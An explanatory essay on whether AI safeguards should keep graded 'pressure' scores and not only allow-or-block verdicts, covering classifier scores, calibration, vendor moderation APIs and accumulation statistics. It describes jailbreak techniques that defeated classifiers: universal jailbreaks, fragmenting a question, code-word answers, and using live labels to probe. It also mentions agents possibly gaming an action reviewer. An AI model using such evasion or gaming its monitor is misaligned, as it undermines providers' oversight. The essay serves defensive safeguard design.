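# Should AI safeguards report how hard they are being pushed, and not only pass or fail?

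## What AI safeguards are and what pressure on them means

AI safeguards are the measures a company uses to prevent harmful use of an AI model. They include filters on what people type, refusals trained into the model, checks on the model's answers, limits on how fast an account may send requests, and monitors that review traffic afterwards. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, each use several at once because any one can fail. Most safeguards produce one of two results, allowed or blocked.

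A safeguard's pass-or-fail verdict determines what happens to one request but reveals little about the person who sent it. Someone who trips a filter once with a homework question and someone who has spent a week rewording the same forbidden request are both recorded as "blocked". A pressure signal is a graded measure of how strongly and persistently someone is trying to get past a safeguard. The question is whether providers should have one in addition to the verdict. Microsoft already offers something similar. Businesses that rent OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud can get an abuse score from 0 to 1 for each of their users, along with the change in that score over time. The dispute is therefore more about the signal's uses and drawbacks than about whether one can be built.

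### The path of a request

Suppose a person asks a hosted chat service how to grow a particular virus. The first safeguard they meet is often a rate limit, which caps how many requests an account may send in a minute or a day, regardless of their content. It keeps a count that usually resets when the period ends, so forty attempts spread over a week would never trigger it.

The input filter comes next. It is usually a classifier, a smaller AI system that scores how likely the request is to be harmful, say from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful). OpenAI splits this work between two models, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). A fast classifier first checks only whether a message is about biology and chemistry or about cybersecurity. If it is, a second model, trained to reason about OpenAI's safety rules, identifies which kind of danger the response falls under, if any, and blocks high-risk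 responses. The two models output a topic, a category of harm and a decision on whether to block the response.

The provider decides whether any of that is kept. Microsoft does not store prompts or answers for content filtering, so the filter step leaves no text to review later, although a separate abuse-monitoring system may sample the flagged material. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) recommends that filters also check the earlier conversation, because a person can spread harmful intent over several turns, which a filter that sees only the latest message can miss.

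If the request gets past the filter, the model itself may decline. A refusal is text with no label, so a person or a program has to read it to recognize it as a refusal. OpenAI reports a test of Astra by the biosecurity group SecureBio that counted outright blocks but also needed a jury of models to identify "soft" refusals, which are answers that never get to the substance.

While the model writes, another classifier checks the answer. For higher-risk uses, OpenAI has classifiers that read the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes. When the activations match a worrying pattern, the service pauses sending text to the user while a second check reviews the content, and the answer then either ends or resumes. In a log of verdicts, a resumed answer looks the same as one that was never flagged.

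The last safeguard works after the fact and determines whether an account deserves a closer look. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a method that summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries for concerns about the account. This reveals behaviour that looks harmful only in aggregate. The record consists of summaries and flags, provided the underlying data still exist.

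A monitor is stateless if it judges each request alone and stateful if it also uses what came before, which depends on the data the provider has kept. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that checking each interaction separately and discarding the data at once is not enough, because the most sophisticated misuse can run over many sessions and accounts. Anthropic therefore began to keep data for 30 days, starting with its Fable 5 model. A stateful monitor also needs identifiers that link requests. OpenAI has a monitor that looks for misbehaviour by the model itself. Some of the requests it checks come from other companies' software and carry no lasting conversation identifier, so the monitor can flag each one but cannot link them into one history.

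### The basic terms

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, for instance by presenting a forbidden request as a scene in a novel. The threshold is the score at which a safeguard starts blocking requests. With a threshold of 0.8, a request that scores 0.79 goes through and one that scores 0.81 does not. Providers may deliberately set the threshold cautiously. Anthropic describes a "safety margin" around Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers, within which they block many harmless requests that the company would rather allow. Anthropic made this margin larger than for earlier models. A wider margin makes a single block weaker evidence about the person who sent the request.

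The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that a safeguard wrongly flags. It means little unless the reader knows what counts as a case, such as a conversation or a session. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a study of defences against jailbreaks, tunes its classifiers to refuse 0.1% of the chats in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) tests its monitor at a rate of 5% per AI agent session. The two rates can't be compared directly, because a long session gives a monitor many more chances to err. The chance of an error also grows with the number of conversations on an account. At 0.1% per conversation, a person with 300 harmless conversations has about a one-in-four chance of at least one wrongful block, if the errors are independent.

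Recall is the share of real attacks that a safeguard catches. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring system had a recall of 94.8% in biology and 80.6% in cybersecurity on a deliberately hard test set.

Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real attacks, and it depends heavily on how rare attackers are. If 100 of 100,000 accounts belong to attackers, a monitor with 90% recall and a false positive rate of 1% per account flags 90 attackers and 999 innocent users, so its precision is about 8%. A monitor used to choose accounts for human review can therefore have high recall and still send reviewers mostly innocent users.

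### Three accounts

Three invented accounts show what a plain record of verdicts leaves out. Account A belongs to a student whom a filter blocked once, by mistake, over a homework question. The owner of account B asked for something forbidden, kept rewording the request, and was blocked forty times. The owner of account C did the same but got an answer on the forty-first try. A log that keeps only the latest verdict for each account shows A and B as blocked and C as allowed. The student looks the same as the owner of B, and the only user who got harmful help looks like an ordinary customer.

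The difference between B and C may also be mostly luck. Suppose each rewording has a 2% chance of getting through, independently of the others. The chance of at least one success in $n$ tries is then $1-0.98^n$, or about 55% for forty tries. B and C behaved alike, but a provider that reacts only to successes will treat them very differently. Real attackers also learn from their failures, so their chance of success per try probably rises. In one of OpenAI's jailbreak tests, the attackers adapt to the model's answers, and the model passes at a budget of $n$ attempts only if it resists all of them.

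### The parts of pressure

Pressure has at least four parts. The first two are how harmful the requests look and how close they come to getting through. Intensity, in its broad sense, covers both, but they differ often enough to be measured separately. The third part is persistence, which is how long and how often the attempts continue after a block. The fourth is breadth, which is how many topics or accounts the attempts cover.

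| | Account A | Account B | Account C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest verdict | Blocked | Blocked | Allowed |
| Intensity (harmfulness) | Low | High | High |
| Persistence | None after the block | Forty blocked attempts | Forty blocked attempts, then a forty-first |
| Breadth | One topic, one account | One topic, one account | One topic, one account |
| Closeness to success | Not applicable | Unknown from verdicts alone | Succeeded |

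Microsoft's description of abuse monitoring on Azure comes close to this list. The system scores customers' usage by the frequency and severity of harmful content, by signs of intent such as repeated jailbreak attempts, and by the trend and urgency of the pattern. The listed factors do not include how close attempts came to succeeding.

Each of the four can have an innocent explanation. Someone whose harmless question the filter wrongly blocked will also reword it, which counts as persistence. Breadth may only mean that the account belongs to a company with thousands of customers, which is why OpenAI asks developers to attach a stable identifier for the end user to each request. Closeness is perhaps the hardest to interpret. If a request's scores keep falling towards the threshold as it is reworded, the person may be disguising the harmful part better or may have removed it.

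Adding intensity, persistence, breadth and closeness to success into one number hides which of them is high. If each is scored out of ten, a person who sends one seriously improper request that almost works might get 9, 1, 1 and 9. Someone who spends a month sending mildly improper requests on every subject, without success, might get 3, 9, 7 and 1. Both total 20, but in the first case engineers should fix the filter that day, while in the second someone should look at the account, which is less urgent.

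Anthropic's draft scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which rates techniques, not people, has the same difficulty. It adds up four scores: how far the technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how little effort it takes to use, and how easy it is to find. A technique can score high on one and low on another, and Anthropic doesn't rely on the sum alone. A zero on the first score ends the rating at the lowest level. Raters may also raise the final level if they think the sum understates the risk, but they may never lower it. A pressure score for accounts would need similar exceptions, but a rule that lets raters raise a level and never lower it might not be fair to a person.

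### The question and its four choices

A graded signal could direct attention to B and C rather than the student, and before the forty-first attempt. OpenAI's threat model lends this some support. In biology, the company worries more about persistent probing than about a single answer that slips past one layer, because it expects a dangerous user to need tailored troubleshooting over many steps. In cybersecurity, it thinks serious help takes dozens to hundreds of turns. If this is right, dangerous use is slow and leaves evidence along the way.

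However, OpenAI presents the biology part as a hypothesis, and attackers can get around it with a universal jailbreak, which works on many different requests without new effort for each. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found such jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of its GPT-5.6 testing that OpenAI describes, often within hours. Its testers had far more insight into the safeguards than an ordinary user has. Someone who starts with a ready-made jailbreak may never be blocked, leaving no pressure to measure, so a low reading is weak evidence that an account is safe.

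The opposing worry is that a graded signal would treat curiosity as evidence of guilt. Much of what the classifiers look for is also legitimate professional work. Anthropic, for example, counts penetration testing, in which professionals attack a system at its owner's request, among the uses that only context separates from crime. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) acknowledges that the company's systems may flag, slow or stop legitimate work, including work with no apparent connection to cybersecurity. If the signal accumulates, repeated errors of this kind could give a legitimate user a bad reputation.

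Measuring accumulated pressure also requires a record of past activity. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, calls logs a valuable and cheap way to find patterns that real-time detection misses, but acknowledges that comprehensive logging raises serious privacy concerns. Attackers could also use a graded reading to track their progress. When OpenAI gave outside testers of GPT-5.6 live classifier labels, which ordinary users do not get, the testers could probe likely weak points far more systematically. They also saw the safety monitor's reasoning, so it is unclear how much the labels alone helped.

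These objections apply to different decisions, because a provider can decide separately whether to produce a signal, store it, act on it and disclose it. It can discard a classifier's score as soon as the classifier has given its verdict. It can also keep scores for research without ever using them to take action on accounts, or restrict an account without telling its owner why.

The four can even fall to different parties. Under the arrangement Anthropic is introducing for business customers, Anthropic's automated systems produce the flags, and the customer's staff receive and handle them. The data can stay in the customer's own cloud storage, encrypted with the customer's keys. Microsoft lets some customers apply to opt out of human review by its employees, but warns that detection may then be less accurate.

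Privacy depends mainly on what the provider stores. False suspicion does harm when someone acts on the signal, and disclosing the signal can coach attackers. Acting and disclosing overlap, because an action that people can notice also discloses something. Warnings and suspensions do so openly, but even a person who finds the service refusing more than it did last week can guess that the account has drawn attention.

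## What is lost when a classifier score becomes a verdict

Suppose a filter blocks every request that scores 0.90 or higher. Four requests come in, scoring 0.02, 0.89, 0.91 and 0.999. The filter lets the first two through and blocks the other two. If the provider logs only the verdicts, the request at 0.89 looks as harmless as the one at 0.02, and the request at 0.91, which might have got through with slightly different wording, looks the same as the one at 0.999.

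On a scale from 0 to 1 the last two scores seem close together, which is misleading. Treated as probabilities, 0.91 means odds of about 10 to 1 that the request is harmful, while 0.999 means odds of 999 to 1. Log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, make such scores easier to compare:

$$\text{log-odds}(s)=\ln\frac{s}{1-s}$$

A score of 0.5 has log-odds of zero, and each step of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

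| Score | Odds that the request is harmful | Log-odds | Verdict at a threshold of 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1 to 49 | −3.9 | Allowed |
| 0.89 | 8.1 to 1 | 2.1 | Allowed |
| 0.91 | 10.1 to 1 | 2.3 | Blocked |
| 0.999 | 999 to 1 | 6.9 | Blocked |

On this scale, the scores 0.89 and 0.91 are only about 0.2 apart but get opposite verdicts, while 0.91 and 0.999 are about 4.6 apart and get the same verdict. The two allowed requests are even further apart, at about 6.

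Many classifiers first compute a logit, a number on the log-odds scale, and then convert it to a score between 0 and 1. A provider can convert the score back to a logit, but it can't recover either number from a pass-or-fail verdict. If a provider considering a new threshold of 0.85 stored last month's scores, it can count how many of that month's requests the new threshold would have blocked. If it stored only verdicts, it has to run the classifier again on the original text, which it may no longer have.

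### A safeguard that already works with grades

Some safeguards base their verdicts on graded scores. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which Anthropic published in January 2026, describes one that guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Its first stage is a probe, a simple classifier that multiplies the model's activations by learned weights and adds up the results. The model computes those activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. For one open model with 27 billion parameters, the paper estimates that the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token (a word or piece of a word), compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The probe produces a logit at every token, and the system keeps a running average so that one odd word does not trigger it.

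When the probe's score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a second classifier, which Anthropic fine-tuned from its small Claude Haiku 4.5 model and which reads the question and the answer together. The system then combines the two logits:

$$z_{\text{final}}=0.55\,z_{\text{probe}}+0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Because the system combines logits rather than verdicts, the strength of the probe's score still affects the final decision. In an invented example, the second classifier is undecided, with a score of 0.5 and therefore a logit of 0, and the final threshold is 0.90. If the probe's score is 0.91, the combined logit is 0.55 × 2.31, or 1.27, which gives a score of 0.78, and the answer continues. If the probe's score is 0.999, the combined logit is 3.80, which gives a score of 0.98, and the system stops the answer. If the probe's output had been only "suspicious" in both cases, the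 result would have been the same.

Combining the probe with a separate classifier also helps because they make different mistakes. The researchers compared classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges in which human testers tried to get weapons information. The probe and a separate classifier agreed less on how to rank those exchanges than two separate classifiers did, and together the probe and classifier let fewer attacks through than either did alone.

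Anthropic tested the system on real traffic for a month from December 1, 2025, in a shadow deployment, meaning it ran alongside the live system without affecting users. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. Out of a million exchanges, 55,000 would have gone to the second stage and 500 would have ended in a refusal. A log of verdicts would record the other 54,500 as passes, just like the 945,000 that the probe didn't escalate. Nearly all of the 54,500 are presumably harmless, since the first stage can be set to escalate readily when a false alarm only leads to a second check. But an attack that narrowly got through is more likely to be among them than among the 945,000.

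Anthropic's summary gives 0.05% as the refusal rate on harmless queries, but the paper's figure covers all queries, so some of the 500 refused queries may have been real attacks. Two earlier designs in the paper had lower rates, refusing slightly under 0.04% of production traffic.

Red-teamers, who try to break a system to test it, made about 198,000 attempts on this one over an estimated 1,736 hours. They found one high-risk vulnerability, and it took 30 hours. A vulnerability counts as high-risk if an attack gets more than five of eight target questions answered in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Nobody found a universal jailbreak that worked on all eight. This is a good result, but the comparison with older systems rests on a single success. Testers had found 13 such vulnerabilities in Anthropic's previous generation of classifiers in 695,000 attempts. At that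 rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7 on average, and if the attempts were independent, there would be about a 12% chance of finding one or none. Experts outside the bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

The saving in computing power is clearer. The paper's headline figure is a 40-fold saving over an experimental design in which one larger classifier read every exchange, but the saving over the previous generation is about 29-fold. Anthropic says the new system adds roughly 1% to computing use on Claude Opus 4 traffic, compared with 23.7% for its first classifiers. Much of the saving comes from using graded scores in stages. A false alarm from the first-stage probe leads to a second check instead of a refusal, so the probe can raise many false alarms without disrupting users.

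The system can do all this without keeping the numbers afterwards. It overwrites the running average with each new token and doesn't need the final logit once the answer is finished. A provider that wanted a pressure signal would have to save these numbers, but the system already computes them. The signal would also be more informative than one from a system whose first stage only sorts by topic, as OpenAI's does, because a high score from a topic classifier may show only that someone asked about biology.

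### What common products return

Developers who build on another company's model depend on what its safeguards return to them. OpenAI's *Moderation*, the guide to a free service that checks text and images, describes unusually detailed results. Developers receive a true-or-false flag and a score from 0 to 1 for each of 13 categories of harm. In the guide's example, a frame from a war film scores 0.86 for violence, which raises the flag, and 0.38 for graphic violence, which does not. OpenAI tells developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policies, and suggests using them in logs, audit trails and queues for human review. However, none of the 13 categories covers attempts to get past a safeguard, so a jailbreak registers only if its subject falls into one of them.

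Several of this service's categories, including the one for advice on illegal acts, work only on text. If someone sends just an image, the service returns 0 for those categories without checking them. If the check fails altogether, it can return an error in place of scores. If a developer logs both cases as zeros, unchecked requests will look harmless.

Microsoft grades harmful content on its Azure cloud but gives only a verdict on jailbreaks, where a grade would be most useful for measuring how hard a safeguard is being pushed. For hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, its text classifier returns a severity from 0 to 7, which developers can reduce to four levels. Its Prompt Shields feature, which looks for jailbreaks and for instructions hidden in documents, returns only whether it detected an attack and whether it filtered the attack.

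That verdict does seem to be based on a finer measure. Microsoft's security monitoring product, Defender, raises one alert when Prompt Shields blocks a jailbreak and a different one when Prompt Shields detects a jailbreak without blocking it. *The Microsoft Defender for AI Alerts* (anas_hadidi, 2025), a Microsoft blog post, gives two possible reasons for the second alert: the customer's settings or "low confidence". The description does not distinguish between these reasons, and both alerts have medium severity.

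Amazon's cloud division, AWS, offers two interfaces to its Bedrock Guardrails. AWS's *Use the ApplyGuardrail API in your application* (2026) describes the older one, which returns a verdict and, for each type of harm, a confidence band of none, low, medium or high. The customer chooses how strict the filter should be. At the "low" setting, it blocks only high-confidence content, according to AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*. But by default, the response includes confidence bands only for content that breached the customer's settings. At this setting, a jailbreak attempt in the medium band would therefore pass and produce the same empty assessment as a question about reliable cars, unless the developer had requested the full output, which AWS offers for debugging.

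AWS's *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application* describes the newer interface as "detect-only". It returns a number for each check, including a separate one for jailbreaks. The developer sets the threshold and decides whether to block, retry or send the case to a person.

| Product | What it returns | What the grade means | What it returns about an allowed request |
|---|---|---|---|
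| OpenAI moderation service | A flag and a score from 0 to 1 in each of 13 categories | Confidence that the content belongs to the category | All scores |
| Microsoft harm categories | A severity from 0 to 7, or four levels | How serious the consequences of showing the content would be | The severity level |
| Microsoft Prompt Shields | Detected or not, filtered or not | No grade | The two true-or-false values |
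| AWS ApplyGuardrail | A verdict and four confidence bands | How likely the content is to be harmful | Nothing by default, the bands on request |
| AWS InvokeGuardrailChecks | A number from 0 to 1 per check, no verdict | How closely the content matches the definition of the harm or attack | All scores, since it blocks nothing |

These grades go to the developer, and whether anyone else should see them is a separate question. Some security teams already use them after the verdict. Elastic's *Unusual High Confidence Content Filter Blocks Detected*, a rule for the company's security software, searches the past hour of Bedrock records every ten minutes for repeated high-confidence blocks, and treats them as a sign of persistent misuse or probing. Requiring high confidence probably keeps out a lot of noise, but if someone's rewordings lower the confidence from high to low while the filter still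 blocks them, they stop triggering the rule just as they get closer to succeeding.

A rate-limit error carries less information than any of these products' answers. According to AWS's *Using the API*, Bedrock returns error 429 when an account sends checks faster than its quota allows, and the developer should retry after increasingly long waits. The error shows only that the account was busy, so a badly written program sending harmless text produces the same error as an automated attack. Because AWS tells developers to retry, a provider that measures persistence by counting attempts after a block should exclude these retries.

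### What the number measures

A sceptic could accept all of this and still deny that a classifier score measures pressure, partly because different companies' scores measure different things. OpenAI's score is a measure of confidence. AWS's *Score definitions* says that the newer Bedrock scores for harmful content and attacks are meant to show how strongly the content fits the definition, not how confident the model is. Microsoft's levels concern the consequences of showing the content. Its example of a level-2 text is "I hate you", which a classifier could recognise as hostile with near certainty even though it is not very serious.

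Ranking requests by a classifier's confidence can put them in the wrong order of importance. Suppose a classifier is 99% sure that one person wants tips on shoplifting and 40% sure that another wants help making a pathogen more dangerous. The shoplifting request would rank first. If the provider counts the first harm as 1 and the second as 1,000, the expected harm is 0.99 for the shoplifting request and 400 for the pathogen request. A measure of intensity would also need a weight for the type of harm, which the classifier's confidence does not include.

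The score is an even weaker guide to intent. A classifier that scores only the text gives a virologist and a would-be poisoner the same score for the same sentence. The user may not have written the part that scored high. Prompt Shields also looks for instructions that a third party has hidden in a document to hijack the model, and in that case the user is the victim. anas_hadidi notes that a user can trigger a Defender alert about invisible characters by unknowingly pasting in a prompt that contains them. On the output side, OpenAI warns that even a refusal can raise a flag if it discusses harmful content.

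### Calibration

The scores may also be wrong even as estimates of harmfulness. A classifier is calibrated if its scores match how often requests are harmful, so about 90% of the requests that score about 0.9 should be harmful. If only 30% are, the classifier is overconfident, though it may still be good at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

One common reason a score overstates the probability of harm is that attacks are more frequent in the training data than in real traffic. Suppose that half of the training examples were harmful and the classifier was perfectly calibrated on them, but only one real request in 10,000 is harmful. If nothing else differs, correcting for this lowers every request's log-odds by ln 9,999, or about 9.2. A score of 0.999 has log-odds of 6.9, which fall to −2.3, a probability of about 9%. A score of 0.91 falls to about 0.1%. A reviewer who took the 0.91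 at face value would think the request was very likely harmful, when about 999 in 1,000 such requests would be harmless. Because the correction subtracts the same amount from every request's log-odds, it doesn't change how the requests are ranked.

Researchers also use "calibrate" to mean setting a threshold that produces a chosen refusal rate, as *Constitutional Classifiers++* does with ordinary chats. Setting a threshold this way does not make a score of 0.9 mean a 90% probability.

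The researchers also deliberately trained the probe away from calibration. If two conversations share the same harmless opening and only one later turns harmful, a calibrated forecast of harm during that opening would be 0.5. A filter that acted on such forecasts while the model was still writing would interrupt many innocent conversations, so the researchers weighted the training to let the probe keep its scores low until harmful content appears. This makes the probe a better filter but worse at forecasting harm. Its early scores will probably show little sign of someone slowly steering a conversation towards something forbidden.

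The meaning of a score can also change over time. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind its moderation service, and warns that policies built on the scores may need recalibrating. A score of 0.7 from March may not be comparable to the same score from September, so a provider that stores scores should also store the classifier version that produced them.

Scores can also depend on the language of the input. In *[Update] InvokeGuardrailChecks API has been added to Amazon Bedrock!*, Jinno (2026), an engineer at a Japanese consultancy, tested the newer Bedrock interface. The sentence "People like you do not deserve respect" scored 0.6 as an insult in English and 0.2 in Japanese. Of five such pairs, four scored lower in Japanese and one scored the same. A jailbreak attempt got the maximum score in both languages. The sample is tiny, and AWS does not present these scores as probabilities,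 so the test shows inconsistent grading more than poor calibration. But a threshold of 0.5 would flag the English insult and miss the Japanese one, and a pressure signal built on such scores would make English speakers look worse for the same behaviour.

A provider can check calibration by having people label a sample of requests from each score range. This is manageable for insults, which are common, but much harder for rare and dangerous requests. If one request in a thousand within a score range is really harmful, reviewers must read several thousand to find a handful, which is too few to estimate the rate well.

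### Attacks that score low

Better calibration would not help much against people who deliberately lower their scores. Any attack that gets past a filter has scored below its threshold, at least on what the filter examined. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes two kinds of attack that beat Anthropic's earlier classifiers. In one, the attacker scatters the pieces of a question through harmless-looking material and has the model put them together. In the other, the model disguises its answer, for instance by replacing the names of chemicals with innocent words, so a classifier that checks only the answer doesn't flag it. A list sorted by score could put such requests at the bottom, well below the homework question from account A.

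An attacker who uses a disguise to get past the filter may get worse help from the model. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74% correctly, but its score fell to 32% with one disguise and 49% with another. The difference between the two disguises is worrying because it suggests, as the researchers point out, that attackers can find others that reduce the model's accuracy less.

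An attack's score also depends on what the classifier reads. An answer full of code words looks innocent alone, but much less so next to the question that set up the code. When Anthropic's researchers had one classifier read both together, testers found about half as many high-risk vulnerabilities per attempt, though this rests on only two successes against the new design. The probe, which reads the model's internal activations, may also help, since Anthropic considers these much harder to manipulate than the final output. If so, a high score from the probe and a low one from the text classifier might mean the attack is disguised. This is speculative, and the gap could just as well be noise, but a provider that keeps only the combined score can't check.

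The strongest support for a pressure signal is that good disguises are hard to find. Tests of Anthropic's previous generation of safeguards found roughly one high-risk vulnerability per 53,000 attempts. Four of the 13 vulnerabilities were universal jailbreaks, which testers said took an average of 27 hours to discover. Many of the failed attempts presumably scored high. A low-scoring attack may therefore follow a long series of higher-scoring attempts, which are visible even if the final one is not.

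The evidence comes from bounty hunters, though, who had little reason to hide their failures. A careful criminal could practise on another company's model, and someone with a ready-made jailbreak may leave no failed attempts. Stored scores also reflect only what the classifier could detect at the time, so when engineers learn of a new way to disguise harmful requests, they can search old traffic for it only if they still have the text.

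### What one score can support

Scores can still be used to rank requests despite many of these problems. Ranking requires only that higher-scoring requests are harmful more often than lower-scoring ones, so the scores need not be calibrated. If a filter blocks 500 requests in a day and reviewers have time for 50, they will find more real attacks among the 50 highest scores than among 50 chosen at random. Scores can be compared fairly only within one category of harm, one language and one version of the classifier. Ranking will also tend to place blatant requests above skilled ones, so reviewers who look only at the top of the list will mostly see clumsy attacks.

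Scores also let engineers find near misses, which are requests that the filter blocked but that almost got through. If the threshold is 0.90, a request that scores 0.91 is a near miss and one that scores 0.999 is not. Engineers can study near misses to learn where the filter might fail next. But a near miss is a poor reason to suspect the person who sent it, because filters most often misjudge borderline requests, especially when the provider has widened its safety margin, as Anthropic did for Claude Fable 5.

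Requests that scored just under the threshold deserve at least as much attention. If one of them was an attack, the filter let it through and the attacker may have got an answer. If a product doesn't keep the scores of the requests it allows, nobody can find the ones that were nearly blocked.

The filter blocked the owner of account B forty times. A single score could show that one request looked very harmful or came close to getting through, but not how determined the person was. All forty scores in order would show whether the rewordings stayed around 0.999 or fell towards 0.91.

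## Adding up one account's attempts over time

A filter that stops almost every forbidden request can still fail against someone who keeps trying. As in the comparison of accounts B and C, if each of $n$ independent attempts gets through with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

Suppose $p$ is 0.001, so the filter stops 99.9% of attempts. An attacker then has about a 10% chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts, and a 63% chance in a thousand. If $p$ is halved, the attacker needs only about twice as many attempts for the same chance.

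Real attempts are not independent, so the formula can be wrong in either direction, and the number of attempts is only a rough guide to the danger. The formula can overestimate the chance of success because small rewordings of a blocked request tend to fail for the same reason as the original, and because attackers differ in skill. Suppose one attacker in ten has a 1% chance per attempt and the other nine have none. The average chance on a first attempt is still 0.1%, but after a thousand attempts each, only about 10% of the attackers have succeeded, not 63%. The formula can also underestimate the chance of success because people learn from what the filter blocks. If an attacker's chance rises steadily from 0.1% to 0.3% over a thousand attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 86%.

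OpenAI worries more about persistent probing than about a single bypass. It expects frequent refusals or bans to create "meaningful friction" for anyone trying to use GPT-5.6 to cause severe biological or chemical harm. For cybersecurity, it argues that if every turn needs a separate jailbreak, the model's work gets worse and the effort required of the attacker rises exponentially.

Whether the attacker's effort rises exponentially with the number of turns depends on what the attacker loses when a turn is blocked. Suppose a task takes 50 turns and each has a 90% chance of getting past the safeguards. If a single block ends the task, for instance because the provider suspends the account, the attacker has about a 0.5% chance of finishing ($0.9^{50}$). If the attacker can retry blocked turns, getting all 50 through takes about 56 tries on average. A provider that treats each block as an isolated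 event lets the attacker retry with almost no penalty.

### Counting blocks

The simplest way to track persistence is to count blocks within a time window and, for example, raise an alarm when an account reaches ten in 24 hours. This requires only the verdict and time of each request. But if account B's forty blocks are spread evenly over a week, they never set off the alarm, because there are fewer than six a day. A longer window would catch slower attackers, but it would also flag more harmless customers who use the service heavily. A count of blocks also leaves out every request the filter allowed, even those that came close to the threshold.

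Some coding agents already use such counts to decide when to stop or hand over to a person. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs commands for a programmer. In its auto mode, a classifier reviews many of these actions in place of the user. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, auto mode pauses after three blocks in a row or twenty in total, and the user has to approve actions again. Any allowed action resets the consecutive count, but the total keeps building through the session. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on several subscription plans would start in this mode from August 14. A persistence signal built from allow-or-block verdicts is therefore already in everyday use, although it measures how hard the agent is pushing rather than how hard the user is.

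OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar limit. It normally works inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, and a separate reviewer agent can decide whether it may act outside. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, Codex stops its current turn after three denials in a row or ten within the last fifty reviews. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) explains that OpenAI stops the agent to reduce the chance that it will game the reviewer. In OpenAI's own use, the reviewer denied about 1% of requests, so ten denials in fifty is about twenty times the usual rate.

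A count also makes a classifier's mistakes less disruptive. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 actions from employees' work. At that rate, a session with 300 harmless actions has about a 70% chance of at least one wrongful block, so ending the session at the first block would make long tasks impractical. If the errors were independent, the chance of three wrongful blocks in a row in such a session would be about 1 in 50,000.

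But the errors are often not independent. Anthropic tells users that repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks context about their infrastructure. If it doesn't recognise a company's internal server, it may block every attempt to send data there. Similarly, if a chat service's filter wrongly flags a nurse's question about overdoses, it will probably flag her rewordings too. Errors with a lasting cause accumulate in a way that random errors rarely do, so they look like persistence under every method of adding up evidence.

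The response to the alarm in Claude Code is mild, since the user can approve the action and carry on. Trębacz and colleagues also found that, after a single denial, Codex reached an acceptable solution without help in more than half of cases. When Claude Code runs unattended, however, there may be nobody to take over. Anthropic originally ended such runs when they reached a limit, but according to its current documentation, the agent continues without the blocked action.

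### Fading sums and sequential tests

A time window counts a block fully until it expires and then not at all. In a fading sum, each block loses weight gradually. With a half-life of one week, a block counts as 1 today, 0.5 after a week and 0.25 after two. If $d$ is the number of days since the previous event and $x_t$ is the weight of the new one, the sum is

$$F_t=2^{-d/7}F_{t-1}+x_t$$

Account B's forty blocks, spread evenly over a week, bring its sum to about 29. After four quiet weeks, the sum falls to just under 2. The student's sum, from a single block, falls from 1 to about 0.06 in the same time. The provider can also use the classifier's score as the weight, so that requests that look more harmful count for more.

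Averaging an account's attempts would be a poor substitute for adding them up, because an attacker could lower the average just by using the service for other things. Forty blocked requests among 4,000 harmless ones, for example, make a block rate of only 1%. *Peak + Accumulation* (2026), which proposes a formula for scoring whole conversations, argues for this reason that evidence should accumulate. One of its precedents is Splunk's security software, which adds points to a risk score for each anomaly.

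Simply adding up an account's blocks penalises heavy use. If a filter wrongly blocks 0.1% of harmless requests, a company that sends 100,000 of them a week will get about 100 wrongful blocks a week. A fair measure has to compare an account's blocks with the number a harmless customer sending as many requests would get.

The sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed during the Second World War, makes this comparison. It weighs two explanations, here that the account belongs to an attacker or to an ordinary user. After each request, it adds the logarithm of how much more likely the result is under the first explanation:

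$$\ln\frac{P(\text{result}\mid\text{attacker})}{P(\text{result}\mid\text{ordinary user})}$$

Suppose a filter blocks 20% of an attacker's requests and 1% of an ordinary user's. Each block adds ln 20, or about 3.0, to the account's running total, and each allowed request subtracts about 0.21. The provider also chooses its acceptable error rates, such as a 0.1% chance of accusing an ordinary user and a 10% chance of clearing an attacker. With these rates, Wald's formulas set the alarm threshold at about 6.8 and the all-clear threshold at about −2.3. Three blocks set off the alarm if at most ten allowed requests come before or between them. If the first eleven requests all pass, the test ends with an all-clear.

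The all-clear is a problem for a service that people use for years, because someone's aims can change or a thief can take over an account. Continuing the test after the all-clear would not help, because after a thousand allowed requests the total would be about −213, and the account could then have more than seventy requests blocked before the alarm.

### The cumulative sum

The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, prevents a harmless history from turning into credit. It adds each new score, subtracts a fixed allowance, and never lets the total fall below zero:

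$$S_t=\max(0,\;S_{t-1}+x_t-k)$$

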